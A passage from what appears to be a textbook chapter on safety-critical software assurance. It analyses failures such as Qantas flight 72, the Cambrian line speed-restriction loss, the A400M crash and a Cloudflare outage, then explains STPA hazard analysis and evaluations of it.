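Neither spike lasted long enough for the computers to reject unit 1. The second spike was present at the one moment when the computers used new values without checking them. They did not limit the rate of change as the false value came in, but they did afterwards, which slowed the return to the correct value.

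Two functions responded to the apparent danger of a stall. One commanded 4 degrees of nose-down elevator and the other 6, for a total of 10. The commands lasted about 1.8 seconds, during which the captain's sidestick had no effect on pitch. The nose dropped to 8.4 degrees below the horizon, and the aircraft lost 690 feet before climbing back.

The movement threw almost everyone who was not strapped in against the ceiling. More than 60 passengers had been sitting with their seat belts unfastened. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured. Twelve people were seriously injured, and another 39 received hospital treatment. A second, smaller pitch-down followed less than three minutes later, and the crew diverted to Learmonth in Western Australia.

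### Why the other protections did not stop it

The data unit ran a range check on its output before the stage at which the values went wrong. The check would probably have missed the false angles of attack anyway, because they were within the allowed range. If the angle used by the flight control computers went above 30 degrees, they switched to a simpler mode without the function that added 4 degrees of elevator. With unit 2 reading 2.3 degrees, a spike of about 58 degrees would have crossed that limit, so a larger error should have caused a gentler pitch-down.

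Each flight control computer also had two channels with separate processors, memory and power supplies. One channel calculated the commands and the other repeated the calculation as a check. Different teams had written the channels' software, but from the same specification, so both contained the same filter. Both channels also received the same spikes from unit 1, so comparing their results could not catch the error.

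The channels eventually disagreed because they sampled the data at slightly different times. Computer 1 then transferred control of the elevators to computer 2, but only after the aircraft had pitched down. Computer 2 was controlling them by the time of the second pitch-down, and it applied the same filter to data from the same faulty unit.

### How the gap got into the filter

Airbus had started with the A320's filter, which did not hold old values. In December 1991, a test flight of the A340, which shared the A330's flight control design, showed that this filter could reject the correct sensor when the two on the other side were briefly wrong. Airbus added the 1.2-second hold to fix this. It considered 1.2 seconds the longest the aircraft could safely use an old value while manoeuvring, so the design made the computers take a new value after that time.

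The safety assessment identified the danger of a nose-down command that the crew could not counteract. The only cause it identified was two units sending wrong data at the same time, at a calculated rate of less than once in a billion flight hours. Airbus told investigators it had assumed that the filter could cope with any fault in a single unit. But the filter could fail if one unit sent a second spike that was present exactly 1.2 seconds after the first began.

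The investigators found no evidence that Airbus had formally recorded its assumption, but they doubted that recording it would have led to more analysis. Listing an assumption may not prompt anyone to test it. An entry such as "the filter copes with any fault in one unit" only repeats the claim that needs testing. A useful entry lists the patterns of bad data the engineers tried, such as a steady error, a drift, one spike or several, and describes what the filter did with each.

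The Australian Transport Safety Bureau thought that engineers could probably have found the gap by examining every type of input in each of the filter's modes, especially when the filter changed modes. This would be extremely difficult for a whole flight control system but is much more practical for a change to one small algorithm. Later guidance would not have led engineers directly to the problem, because DO-178B, issued in December 1992, tells developers to determine how incoming data can fail but does not specify which kinds of failure to consider.

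### What isolation contained on flight 72

The faulty unit did not disturb the other two, which worked normally throughout the flight. It also did not corrupt the flight control computers' memory or stop them from running. Isolation therefore preserved two correct measurements of the angle of attack. The accident happened because the computers briefly used an average that included the faulty unit's wrong measurement, without comparing that measurement with the other two.

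Other features limited the harm. The two functions could not have commanded much more elevator than they did, and neither would have responded to such short spikes close to the ground. The investigators thought it very unlikely that the flaw could have destroyed an aircraft, and they classed its effect as hazardous, one step below catastrophic.

This was the only such event in 28 million flight hours on A330 and A340 aircraft, a rate of about $3.6\times10^{-8}$ per hour. Certification guidance allowed up to $10^{-7}$ for a hazardous effect. One event is weak evidence that the design met this limit, though. At a true rate of exactly $10^{-7}$, the expected number of events would be 2.8, and the chance of seeing no more than one would still be

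$$e^{-2.8}(1+2.8)\approx 0.23.$$

Airbus first gave pilots a procedure for switching off a unit with this fault. In December 2008 the same fault occurred on another Qantas A330. The crew switched off the unit's air data after 28 seconds, and the aircraft did not pitch down. Airbus later redesigned the filter.

### Turkish Airlines flight 1951

On 25 February 2009, a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737-800 was approaching Amsterdam when its left radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground, showed −8 feet. The Dutch Safety Board (2010) found that the autothrottle reduced thrust as if the aircraft were in the final phase of its approach. The aircraft stalled and crashed short of the runway, killing five passengers and four crew.

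A reviewer would list the height from the left radio altimeter as the input, and the assumption that a reading near zero means the aircraft is about to touch down. If that assumption is false, the autothrottle removes thrust in the air. A range check might well have accepted the reading of −8 feet, since it has to allow readings close to zero during a landing. A freshness check would not have helped if the altimeter kept sending new messages with the same wrong height. Comparing the reading with one from a second altimeter could have exposed the disagreement, but the autothrottle would have needed other evidence, such as altitude from air pressure, to tell which was right. Flight control software on the later Boeing 737 MAX also acted on a single sensor.

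The pilots were another possible check. Lacagnina (2010) reports in *Automation at Odds* that they did not heed signs that the aircraft was losing speed until the stall warning, and that they applied full thrust too late. Dekker (2009), in *Report of the Flight Crew Human Factors Investigation*, treats the accident as an "automation surprise", in which an automatic system does something its operators do not expect. Relying on pilots to catch a bad reading is therefore also an assumption, and a weak one if they do not know which systems use that reading.

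The accounts of the crash do not describe the altimeter corrupting another component's software or taking its processor time, so a partition around the autothrottle would have had nothing to block. The false height misled the autothrottle but not the autopilot, and Lacagnina writes that it caused the two to diverge. But both were controlling the same aircraft, so the bad data still affected the whole flight, because an aircraft that keeps to its approach path with too little thrust loses speed.

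## Checking stored data and configuration files

An assured core also acts on data that someone loaded into it days or years earlier. An engine controller reads calibration values, and a signalling computer reads speed limits from a database. These data can change what a program does without any change to its code.

Suppose an engine controller calculates torque as $T = k s$, where $s$ is a sensor signal and $k$ is a calibration value that the manufacturer measured for that engine. If the stored $k$ is 10 per cent too high, the controller will overestimate the torque by 10 per cent even if its code is correct. If $k$ is missing, the controller cannot calculate torque from the signal.

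Developers put such values in files to be able to change them without rewriting and retesting the program. The files therefore often come from outside the assured development process, for example from a spreadsheet, a database query or a maintenance laptop. These tools run on other computers, where the core's partition gives no protection. The partition itself may depend on such a file, because partitioning operating systems commonly read their memory areas and time slots from configuration tables.

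The checks that work on live inputs are less useful for stored data. A rate-of-change check can't catch a wrong constant, because the constant doesn't change, and comparing several computers won't reveal the error if they all loaded the same file.

### Four questions about each file

For each file that the core reads, a reviewer should establish:

1. Who produces it, and with which tools?
2. To what level did developers assure those tools, or check the file itself?
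3. How does anyone verify the data after loading?
4. What does the program do if the data are missing, stale or malformed?

If the answer to the second question is a lower level than the core's, something else has to make up the difference, usually an independent check of the finished file. The reviewer then has to ask whether that check is really independent.

A common answer to the third question is a checksum, a number calculated from the file's contents. If the core recalculates it after loading and gets a different number, the file has changed on the way. But if an engineer typed the wrong value before the tool calculated the checksum, the two numbers will still match. To catch that error, someone has to compare the loaded values with their original source, such as the engine maker's test record, and confirm that the file belongs to this engine.

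The fourth question has different answers for different faults:

| Fault in the data | How the program can detect it | A response that may be safe |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | A list of the items it needs | Refuse to start, or assume the most restrictive value |
| Stale | A version number or expiry date | Ask for new data, and restrict operation until they arrive |
| Malformed | Checks on size, format and identity | Reject the file and keep the last valid one, if old data are still safe |
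| Well formed but wrong | Often it cannot | Rely on checks made before and after loading |

The program should check for missing data while it can still safely refuse to start, such as when the aircraft is at the gate. Refusing to start is not reasonable for an engine controller in flight.

### Lost speed restrictions on the Cambrian line

Trains on the Cambrian lines in Wales run without lineside signals. A computer called the radio block centre sends each train speed limits and a movement authority, which is permission to travel along a stretch of track. Equipment on the train displays the limit and supervises the train's speed.

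On the morning of 20 October 2017, four trains ran on the coastal part of the network without its seven temporary speed restrictions. The restrictions gave people using level crossings enough time to see a train coming. One train approached a crossing at 80 km/h where the limit was 30 km/h. There was no accident, and the driver reported a fault with his display.

*Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (UK Rail Accident Investigation Branch, 2019) traces the path of the missing data. Railways grade their systems by safety integrity level (SIL), from SIL 1 to SIL 4, the strictest.

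| Part of the path | What it did with temporary restrictions | Assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Signallers' terminal | Accepted new restrictions and displayed those in force | Part of GEST, designed to SIL 2 |
| GEST server | Sent restrictions to the radio block centre and compared its reply with what signallers had entered | SIL 2 |
| Server's database | Kept copies for use when the server restarted | A commercial product, with no effective protection against corrupted contents |
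| Radio block centre | Put the restrictions into movement authorities | SIL 4 |

The radio block centre stored permanent speed limits in non-volatile memory, which survives a restart, but stored temporary ones in volatile memory, which is erased. After every restart, a SIL 4 computer therefore depended on a SIL 2 server for the temporary limits. The centre restarted itself as a precaution 10 to 12 times a year, when a situation arose that its programmers had not foreseen.

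The sequence RAIB considered most likely begins with a corrupted database entry. The database held each restriction twice, once with its location in kilometres and once as a distance from a track beacon, and a shared identity linked the two records. If the identity in one record changed, a server that restarted and read the database could not match the records, and part of its program, the Operation thread, stopped. At first this had no effect on trains, because the radio block centre still had the restrictions in memory.

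Shortly after 23:00 on 19 October, the radio block centre restarted and lost the speed restrictions. The server should have sent them again, but the Operation thread, which handled this task, did not do so. The centre treated the absence of restrictions as permission for trains to run at normal speed.

The same thread also updated the signallers' display, but only when something changed. With the thread stopped, the display kept showing the restrictions from before the restart, marked in green as correctly applied. The signallers compared the display with a printed list, as their procedure required, and the two matched. The software had also enabled the button for resuming service, which it should have blocked if the data did not match.

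The server had watchdogs, but they monitored its links to the terminal and the radio block centre. Two other threads kept sending a message over those links every half second, so the watchdogs detected no fault. Toyota's watchdog could also miss the death of the task that controlled the throttle. On the Cambrian line, an error message appeared briefly on a screen in an equipment room where nobody normally worked.

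### Why the signallers' check added so little

Ansaldo STS, the supplier, knew that a SIL 2 server was not good enough on its own, and relied on the signallers' check to make up the difference. A simple calculation shows what that requires. Let $r$ be the rate at which the server fails to restore the restrictions, and $m$ the probability that the signallers miss the failure. The rate of undetected failures is $rm$. If $r$ were $10^{-7}$ per hour, for example, reaching the $10^{-9}$ associated with SIL 4 would require

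$$m = \frac{10^{-9}}{10^{-7}} = 0.01.$$

Careful signallers with a reliable display might achieve this. But when one fault both stops the upload and freezes the display, $m$ is close to 1 for that fault, however careful the signallers are.

The display therefore needed a separate data path from the upload, but the requirements did not explicitly include this. Ansaldo STS engineers in France wrote the software requirements, and colleagues in Spain developed the software, probably without knowing the paths had to be separate. The hazard analysis required the display to always match the data in the radio block centre, but the test for that requirement did not cover a stopped thread, and Ansaldo STS could not produce any analysis of one.

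Reusing an earlier safety case made the gap harder to see. Much of the Cambrian case relied on a version of GEST for a French high-speed line that was still in development. The French project later moved its temporary restrictions into non-volatile memory, mainly so that track staff would not have to check them after each restart. The move also happened to remove the weakness. The Cambrian system kept the old arrangement, and neither Network Rail, which owns the line, nor its independent assessor knew that the French design had changed.

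RAIB calls the database corruption only "probable" because staff deleted the database and overwrote the server's event log while restoring service. In laboratory tests, a corrupted identity could stop the thread, and a stopped thread reproduced the symptoms. There is strong evidence that one thread could defeat both the upload and the check, even if something other than corruption stopped it that night.

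*Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (Stewart, 2024), a letter from Britain's rail regulator, reports that the radio block centre has kept temporary restrictions in non-volatile memory since May 2022. Tests showed that the 2017 failure could no longer occur. The claim that the new software meets SIL 4 rests mainly on compliance with development standards rather than on testing.

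The letter also describes a different design on HS1, the high-speed line between London and the Channel Tunnel. If an interlocking there (a computer that prevents conflicting train routes) restarts, it automatically applies all the remote protections in its area. This restrictive default makes a loss of data safer whatever caused it, whereas non-volatile memory makes the loss less likely. Applying the protections delays trains, which is probably acceptable if restarts are rare.

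### Missing engine data on the A400M

On 9 May 2015, an Airbus A400M military transport crashed near Seville on its first flight, killing four of the six crew. Each of its four engines had its own electronic control unit, yet three engines stopped responding properly within minutes of take-off.

Little of the official evidence is public. Airbus' *Statement regarding Accident Information Transmission (AIT) to A400M operators* passed on the Spanish investigators' preliminary finding that engines 1, 2 and 3 had their "power frozen" after lift-off and did not respond to the crew. DW's *Airbus orders A400M engine checks* (2015) reported that Airbus had already told operators to check the control units on every engine.

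The missing-data explanation comes from press reports. According to unnamed sources in Reuters' *A400M probe focuses on impact of accidental data wipe*, someone accidentally erased the "torque calibration parameters" of three engines during software installation. Each engine's computer needed its own set of these parameters to interpret the engine's signals. Fortune (2015), citing the German newspaper Handelsblatt, reported that the engine software had no known bugs and that workers had installed it incorrectly.

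The best account is Hepher (2017), *Airbus knew of software vulnerability before A400M crash*. This Reuters article is based on extracts from the investigators' confidential report and three people familiar with the inquiry. The extracts confirmed that the engines had lost their data. The first installation attempt had failed and wiped the files, and the later upload did not restore them. Evidence from the investigation therefore supports the explanation, but outsiders cannot check the investigators' reasoning.

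On this evidence, the installation falls short on most of the four questions. Airbus workers loaded the software using Airbus's own system, but the engine makers' consortium, Europrop International, argued that its staff should have loaded it using theirs. Nobody noticed the missing data before the flight. The control units gave no cockpit alert on the ground, and the first warning came at 400 feet, according to a safety document that Reuters saw.

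According to Hepher's sources, the three engines then froze at maximum power and air traffic controllers told the crew to stay at 1,500 feet; when the pilots reduced thrust to comply, all three locked at idle, leaving only one engine working.

Freezing the power is a sensible way to stop a fault in one engine from doing more damage, because the other three can still be controlled normally. Freezing is far more dangerous when three engines lose their data together. One person familiar with the project told Reuters that nobody had imagined this. Separate controllers did not help, because the same installation process had removed the data from three of them.

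Regulators had reviewed the lack of a ground warning in 2014 and accepted it because they thought a failure unlikely and installation included extra checks. In October of that year, the engine makers warned Airbus and the European Aviation Safety Agency that installation errors could erase engine data without alerting technicians. Investigators attributed the actual loss to a technical problem rather than the human error described in the warning, but they still judged the response inadequate and said the warning should have led to a fuller analysis of the installation process. A check for the parameters before engine start would have detected their loss from either cause, and a failed check would only have delayed the flight.

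### One generated file at Cloudflare

Software unrelated to safety can fail in much the same way. Cloudflare runs a worldwide network that carries traffic between websites and their visitors. On 18 November 2025, one bad file disrupted it for several hours (Cloudflare, 2025).

Cloudflare uses a machine learning model to estimate whether each request comes from a person or a bot. The model reads a file listing the features, or traits, it uses. A database query generated this file every five minutes, and Cloudflare quickly sent it to every machine because bots change tactics fast.

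That morning, engineers changed the database's permissions so that users could see details of more tables. The query did not specify which database it wanted, so it began returning duplicate rows. The file normally listed about 60 features, and the receiving software allowed 200. The new file exceeded that limit. (Cloudflare describes the file as roughly doubling, which would give only about 120 features, so its account leaves part of the growth unexplained.)

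Cloudflare was running two versions of its traffic software. The newer version detected the oversized file but could not handle the error, so it crashed and visitors saw error pages. The older version kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero, which could make customers' sites block real people. A reviewer should look for both outcomes. A size check is of little use if the program crashes when the check fails, and a program that keeps running may produce wrong results that nobody notices.

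Engineers stopped the system from generating new files and sent out an earlier one. Most traffic recovered about three hours after the first errors. Cloudflare now plans to check files from its own systems as strictly as it checks input from users.

Whether it is safe to fall back on the last good data depends on what the data are for. Going back to an old file worked because a slightly outdated list of bot traits does little harm. But old data on the Cambrian signallers' display were dangerous because they hid a change in what trains were receiving.

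### What the standards ask of data

DO-178C, the aviation software standard, requires a parameter data item to have the same level as the software that uses it. Parameter data items are data, such as configuration tables, that influence a program's behaviour without changing its executable code and that developers manage as separate items. A configuration table for a Level A program therefore needs Level A assurance.

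Developers can verify the data separately from the code, so they don't have to retest the program for every new file. To do so, they must show that the program works correctly with any file that follows the defined structure and limits, and handles files that do not. They must also check that each file has the right structure, contains nothing undefined, and holds correct and consistent values. If they rely on a tool's output without verifying it, they must qualify the tool.

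These rules would help with a wrong value in a table, but they mainly concern the file that developers release. On the A400M, the engine data were reportedly no longer in the control units, so a correct file would not have helped unless someone confirmed that it was still there after installation. Data that operators enter during service, like the Cambrian speed restrictions, are also hard to check through a process that approves files before release.

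Railways had a broader rule, set out in a 2005 specification that RAIB quotes, which required people to collect, interpret and allocate data about the network to a quality matching SIL 4. The specification made no exception for temporary restrictions, but it did not require engineers to check whether the upload and the display depended on the same software thread.

The Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British professional body, publishes *Data Safety Guidance* for many industries. Analysts who follow it identify the data a system uses and the properties that matter for safety, such as accuracy, completeness and timeliness. They then ask what could happen if the data lost each property, and choose stronger protection where the risk is greater. The guidance covers data throughout its life, including data that people enter or change after a system goes into service.

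The guidance is voluntary, and the results depend on how well analysts know the system. On the Cambrian line, analysts had already identified a wrong display as a hazard and specified that the display must match the radio block centre. Finding the flaw also required tracing how the display got its data and asking what would happen if any program along the way stopped.

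## Finding commands that are unsafe in context or in sequence

An assured core can receive correct data, load correct settings and still give a command at the wrong moment. Reverse thrust slows an aircraft on the runway but can make it uncontrollable in the air, so the command's safety depends on when the software gives it. A partition does not block a mistimed command, because it has to let the core command its own devices.

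System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which builds on Leveson's accident model STAMP, is a procedure for finding such commands. Leveson and Thomas (2018), who developed the method at MIT, divide it into four steps in their handbook:

1. Decide which losses to prevent and which hazards could lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure, a diagram of what controls what.
3. List the unsafe control actions, which are commands that lead to a hazard in a particular context, or whose absence does.
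4. Work out scenarios that would explain each unsafe control action.

### How the procedure works

A loss is anything the system's stakeholders will not accept, such as deaths or a wrecked aircraft. Hazards describe the whole system, so "the aircraft cannot stop on the remaining runway" is a hazard but "the brakes fail" is not. Naming one component draws attention away from other reasons the aircraft might not stop. Analysts reverse each hazard to get a constraint, here that the aircraft must be able to stop on the remaining runway. Leveson and Thomas suggest starting with no more than about ten hazards.

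The control structure is a diagram in which each controller, human or software, sits above whatever it controls. Arrows pointing down are commands, and arrows pointing up are feedback. The diagram shows functions rather than wiring or memory, so two programs in separate partitions still appear side by side above a device they both command. This helps test a containment claim, because a diagram of the partitions would show the two programs as unconnected.

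The Boeing 787 shows what such a diagram can reveal. One of its computers monitored the batteries for smoke and could run fans and open valves to clear it. A separate power management system shut down electronics if a battery discharged too fast. Thomas (2018), in *A new approach to software safety using STPA*, describes a battery fire in which the power system shut down the ventilation computer, and smoke reached the cabin. Both systems met their requirements. A control structure that included both would have shown that the power system could shut down the ventilation computer just when it was needed to clear smoke. US investigators traced the fire to a short circuit inside the battery, so the interaction explains only why smoke reached the cabin.

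Next, analysts take each command in the diagram and ask whether it could be unsafe in any of four ways. The examples here come from the handbook's analysis of a controller that applies an aircraft's wheel brakes automatically:

| Type of unsafe control action | Example |
|---|---|
| Not provided | The controller does not brake during the landing roll, although the pilots have armed it |
| Provided | The controller brakes during a normal takeoff |
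| Too early, too late or out of order | The controller starts braking too long after touchdown |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The controller releases the brakes before the aircraft has slowed to taxiing speed |

"Provided" also covers a command of the wrong strength or direction, such as braking harder on one side. "Stopped too soon or applied too long" applies only to commands that last for some time.

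Analysts write each unsafe control action as a sentence that gives the controller, the type, the action and the context, and add a reference to the hazard it leads to. In "the brake controller provides the brake command during a normal takeoff", the type is "provides". The context has to be the real state of the aircraft. "The controller brakes when it wrongly registers a landing" is a poor entry because it assumes one cause, and analysts might not look for others.

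Analysts keep an unsafe control action on the list even if the design has a safeguard against it, because the safeguard may fail or may not suit the situation. In a partitioned system, they therefore cannot cross out a dangerous command just because a monitor in another partition is supposed to catch it.

Finally, analysts work backwards from each unsafe control action to its possible causes. The controller may break down, follow a flawed rule or a bad command from another controller, or have a wrong process model (its representation of the aircraft's state). In one of the handbook's scenarios, the anti-skid system makes the measured wheel speed drop briefly to zero, so the brake controller treats the rolling aircraft as stationary and does not brake. Analysts also look for reasons a correct command might not be carried out properly, such as a stuck valve.

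### The braking logic at Warsaw

In September 1993, Lufthansa flight 2904, an Airbus A320, landed at Warsaw in a crosswind, ran off the end of the wet runway and caught fire. Two people died and 51 were seriously injured.

The aircraft's software prevented the thrust reversers from deploying in flight, and the pilots could not override it. It detected a landing from two conditions, a load of at least 6.3 tons on each main landing gear strut and wheels turning at 72 knots or more. The crosswind caused the aircraft to touch down on one side first, leaving the other strut unloaded. The wheels on the runway slid over the water without spinning up. According to Thomas, the wheel brakes did not work for 4 seconds and the reversers did not deploy for 9 seconds, by which time the aircraft was 1,525 metres along a 2,800-metre runway.

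The software also kept the spoilers from deploying. These panels on the wings reduce lift and so press the wheels onto the runway, which would have helped to meet the software's own conditions.

An STPA analysis of this logic could start with two hazards: the aircraft cannot stop on the remaining runway, and reverse thrust acts in flight. In the control structure, the pilots command the landing logic, which commands the reversers, brakes and spoilers. The logic's feedback is the load on the struts and the speed of the wheels. Analysts can then build a context table for the command to deploy the reversers:

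| Real state of the aircraft | Logic deploys them | Logic does not deploy them | Logic deploys them late | Logic stows them too soon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In flight | Hazard: pilots may lose control | Safe | Hazard, as for any deployment in flight | Does not apply |
| Landing roll | Safe | Hazard: aircraft may overrun | Hazard: aircraft may overrun | Hazard: aircraft may overrun |
| Normal takeoff | Hazard: aircraft may not reach flying speed | Safe | Hazard, as for any deployment during takeoff | Does not apply |
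| Rejected takeoff | Safe | Hazard: aircraft may overrun | Hazard: aircraft may overrun | Hazard: aircraft may overrun |

A 2008 accident that killed four people in South Carolina shows why the row for a rejected takeoff matters too. The tyres of a Learjet 60 disintegrated during takeoff and damaged the sensors on its landing gear. When the pilots tried to stop, the computer treated the aircraft as airborne, so it did not carry out their command for reverse thrust and increased forward thrust instead.

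For Warsaw, the relevant unsafe control action is: "The landing logic deploys the reversers too late during the landing roll, after the pilots have selected them." The scenarios then have to explain why the logic might not register a landing. Thomas does not say whether the software needed both conditions or only one, or which braking aid depended on which condition. The next table therefore tries both rules:

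| Landing | 6.3 tons on each strut | Wheels at 72 knots | If the rule needs both conditions | If the rule needs only one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm, on a dry runway | Yes | Yes | Deploys | Deploys |
| Gentle, on a dry runway | Not at first | Yes | Waits | Deploys |
| Firm, on a flooded runway | Yes | Not at first | Waits | Deploys |
| One side first, on a flooded runway | Not at first | Not at first | Waits | Waits |

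The landing at Warsaw belongs in the last row, where the aircraft has to wait under either rule.

All of these scenarios can happen when the sensor readings are correct. At Warsaw, one strut really was unloaded and the wheels were turning slowly, whereas on Qantas flight 72 the flight control computers acted on wrong data from a faulty unit. Thomas points out that the usual precautions, such as duplicate sensors, tests with a failed sensor and a requirement that several sensors agree, would have worked as intended. Extra sensors of the same kind would only have confirmed that the strut was unloaded. The mistake was in the rule that an aircraft with these readings must still be flying.

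Reversing the unsafe control action gives a constraint: when the pilots select reverse thrust during the landing roll, the logic must deploy the reversers within $T$ seconds of touchdown, including on a wet runway and in a crosswind. To choose $T$, suppose that the aircraft touches down at speed $v$ with $M$ metres of runway to spare, and barely slows until the reversers deploy. Then

$$T \le \frac{M}{v}.$$

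At 140 knots, or 72 metres per second, a margin of 300 metres would allow a delay of about 4 seconds. A delay of 9 seconds would use up about 650 metres. The speed and margin are only illustrative, but engineers can test a constraint that includes a number.

This constraint can conflict with the one that forbids reverse thrust in flight, because logic that registers a landing more easily is also more likely to register one by mistake. After the accident, Airbus cut the load threshold from 6.3 tons to 2 tons. The change should let the logic detect a gentle landing sooner, but a strut still in the air carries no load, so it would not meet even the new threshold. Engineers would also have to check that nothing in flight could produce a reading of 2 tons.

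The handbook's scenario for a brake controller that does not brake after landing includes a wet runway and a crosswind among the possible causes. The Warsaw accident is therefore a good example for teaching STPA but poor evidence that the method would have identified these conditions beforehand, because Leveson and Thomas wrote the handbook 25 years after the accident. An analyst in the 1980s would have had to think of both conditions without the handbook.

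### Commands in the wrong order

Some commands are safe only after another command has taken effect. In 2012, a Tupolev airliner touched down softly in Moscow in a crosswind. The switches that detect weight on the wheels did not activate, so the thrust reversers stayed stowed. The pilots expected the reversers to deploy as usual and quickly raised engine power to stop sooner. Without the reversers, the extra power pushed the aircraft forwards, and it hit a highway embankment.

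High engine power slows an aircraft when the thrust reversers are deployed but otherwise speeds it up. The unsafe control action was the pilots applying power before the reversers had deployed. An analysis limited to the software would have covered the reversers but missed this action. One possible constraint is that the engines must not respond to a demand for high reverse power until sensors confirm that the reversers are deployed.

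The false leg signals that probably caused the loss of Mars Polar Lander also caused a timing problem. The software had to shut down the descent engines immediately after touchdown, because engines that kept running could damage the craft, but shutting them down earlier would make it fall. The command was therefore unsafe if it was missing, late or early, and the software relied on very sensitive leg sensors to time it.

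According to Leveson and Thomas, the false signals may have been missing from the software requirements because the software was not supposed to be running at that stage. The software engineers had decided to start it early to even out the load on the processor. That was a sensible reason, but the change in order meant the software was already reading the sensors when the legs unfolded. The engines shut down about 40 metres above the surface.

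STPA would turn this into a constraint on sequence, requiring the software to ignore signals from the legs until the legs have finished unfolding. The software would also have to clear any signals it recorded during the unfolding. Otherwise, even if it waited to act on the signals, a momentary one it had stored could stop the engines much later.

Finding that constraint required knowledge the software team may not have had. Thomas quotes an official report on the loss, which says tests had already shown that the legs were likely to produce such signals. The report suggests that the mechanical designers may not have told the systems and software engineers in time. Lutz had found the same weakness on Voyager and Galileo. STPA prompts analysts to ask what could make the legs signal a landing too early, but someone still has to ask the people who tested the legs.

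### Comparisons by people who developed STPA

ARP 4761, the aviation industry's guidance on safety assessment, illustrates its methods with an aircraft's wheel brake system. Fleming, Thomas and Leveson (2015), in *A Comparison of SAE ARP 4761 and STPA Safety Assessment Processes*, applied STPA to the same system and compared the results. Fabre (2014), in *A comparison of STPA and ARP 4761*, quotes the conclusion of a 2014 MIT report on this comparison. According to that conclusion, STPA identified hazards that the ARP 4761 process had omitted, particularly ones involving software, human factors and operations, but developers still need to verify their software under DO-178C.

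Two of the three evaluators had developed STPA, and they could read the published analysis before doing their own. The published analysis was meant to teach a process, so a team certifying a real aircraft might have been more thorough.

Peter Ladkin, a safety specialist at Bielefeld University, discussed the comparison in a mailing-list post, *A comparison of STPA and ARP 4761* (2014). He calls redoing a worked example a standard way to compare methods but is wary of generalizing too much from it. He argues that the traditional methods very likely do miss things, because so many papers find gaps in them, despite the common objection that anyone can improve a technique until it does better on a chosen example. STPA has also missed problems. Daniel Jackson found some by applying a different method to an example from one of Leveson's books, and one of Ladkin's colleagues then found more that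 Jackson seemed to have missed.

Ladkin nevertheless agrees with the MIT group that the traditional methods are not good enough. He notes that they did not reveal how bursts of false data could make the Qantas A330 pitch down. He disagrees about the remedy and thinks engineers could do much better by adding completeness checks to the methods they already know. His examples support both points by showing that a fresh analysis with another method often finds something new. That is a reason to use more than one method and not to treat STPA's list as complete.

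*Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024) describes a larger evaluation, sponsored by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). About 20 FAA specialists took part, along with others from NASA, the UN's civil aviation agency and the European and Brazilian regulators. Thomas had helped develop STPA, and Van Houdt was one of the project's sponsors.

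The participants learned STPA and applied it to real systems that had already been through the standard assessments. They then compared their findings with problems found in service, which they had not known about beforehand. According to the report, they found real flaws that earlier teams had overlooked. In a survey at the end, more than two-thirds agreed on every question, and all of them said STPA added something to current practice.

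The survey measures participants' opinions of a method they had just learned from its supporters. The report does not include counts of the flaws they found or missed. It also compares their work with older analyses by other teams, so some of the improvement may have come from a second look. Most participants believed that STPA would catch the problems of the Boeing 737 MAX more reliably than current methods, but investigators had already published those problems, and some respondents had missed part of the discussion.

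An appendix to the report contains better evidence. Rolls-Royce had designed, reviewed and test-flown an engine control system for two years before analysts applied STPA to it. They found 30 additional causes of unsafe behaviour, and several led to late design changes. Other control systems with the same intended functions entered service without an STPA analysis. Twice, such a system unexpectedly shut down both of an aircraft's engines in ways the earlier analysis of the Rolls-Royce system had described. The changes made to software and procedures after the second shutdown matched requirements the analysts had written years before.

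This comes close to a real prediction, which analyses of past accidents cannot offer. Its main weaknesses are that the account comes from Thomas and that the shutdowns happened on systems similar to the one the analysts had studied.

One participant in the FAA project suggested that a system built mostly to Level C, with Level A monitors and a thorough STPA analysis, might be better than one in which every critical component met Level A under current standards. Nobody in the project tested this idea.

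### Comparisons by other engineers

In *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (2017), Sulaman, Beer and colleagues compared the two methods on a system that warns a driver of a collision ahead and brakes if the driver does not respond. They wanted an independent test because earlier comparisons had come from people involved in developing STPA. One of them had already analysed the system with STPA. Another, who had not seen the results, used failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which lists the ways each component can fail and the effects of each failure. Both had the same documents and took about the same time.

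STPA produced 22 hazards and FMEA produced 21. The paper's diagram shows 13 in common, 9 found only with STPA and 8 found only with FMEA. Its line-by-line matching leaves 11 STPA hazards without a match, because two broad STPA entries each cover two FMEA entries. The proportion of software problems was similar for both methods, but STPA gave more detailed causes, such as delayed messages.

In this study, only the FMEA analyst listed a failure to switch from automatic to manual braking, or an attacker who imitates one of the sensors. This is a counterexample to Leveson and Thomas's statement that, in all the evaluations they know of, STPA found everything the traditional methods found and more.

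Each method had one analyst, so the differences may come from the people rather than the methods. The STPA analysis also departed from the later handbook. Many of its entries have no context, and the analyst rated a missing collision warning as negligible because the automatic brakes should prevent the crash. The handbook tells analysts not to dismiss an unsafe control action because of a safeguard. A stricter analysis might have found more, but the study is still useful evidence of what an engineer outside the MIT group gets from the method.

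In the most recent comparison, *An Integrated Model-Based Safety Analysis of Stall Warning and Protection Systems*, Nanda, Jahagirdar and Erabhovi (2026) studied equipment that shakes the control column when a wing is close to stalling and pushes the column forward if the pilot does not react. The software runs on an integrated modular avionics platform with ARINC 653 partitions. Standard methods identified 8 failure conditions and 12 minimal cut sets (the smallest combinations of faults that cause a failure). STPA identified 31 unsafe control actions, and Nanda and colleagues report that the other analyses missed 9 of them.

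The three totals count different things, so 31 is not a better score than 12. In the list of 31, three entries about adjusting the control surfaces appear twice with the same action and type. Other entries, such as "error in pitch angle output", describe bad data rather than a command. Most entries state no context, although the same command may be safe in one situation and dangerous in another.

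One of the new findings is a delayed push on the control column when a sensor signal drops out. A complete entry would give the unsafe control action as "the stall protection system pushes the column too late while the wing is close to stalling" and list the lost signal as one of its causes. Engineers could then look for other causes of the same delay, including a partition waiting for its next time slot. None of the 31 entries mentions the partitions, so the study provides little evidence of how well STPA tests a containment claim.

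### Effort, judgement and probabilities

Critics can fairly object that STPA takes a lot of work. Ten commands, four types of unsafe control action and five yes-or-no conditions already give

$$10 \times 4 \times 2^5 = 1{,}280$$

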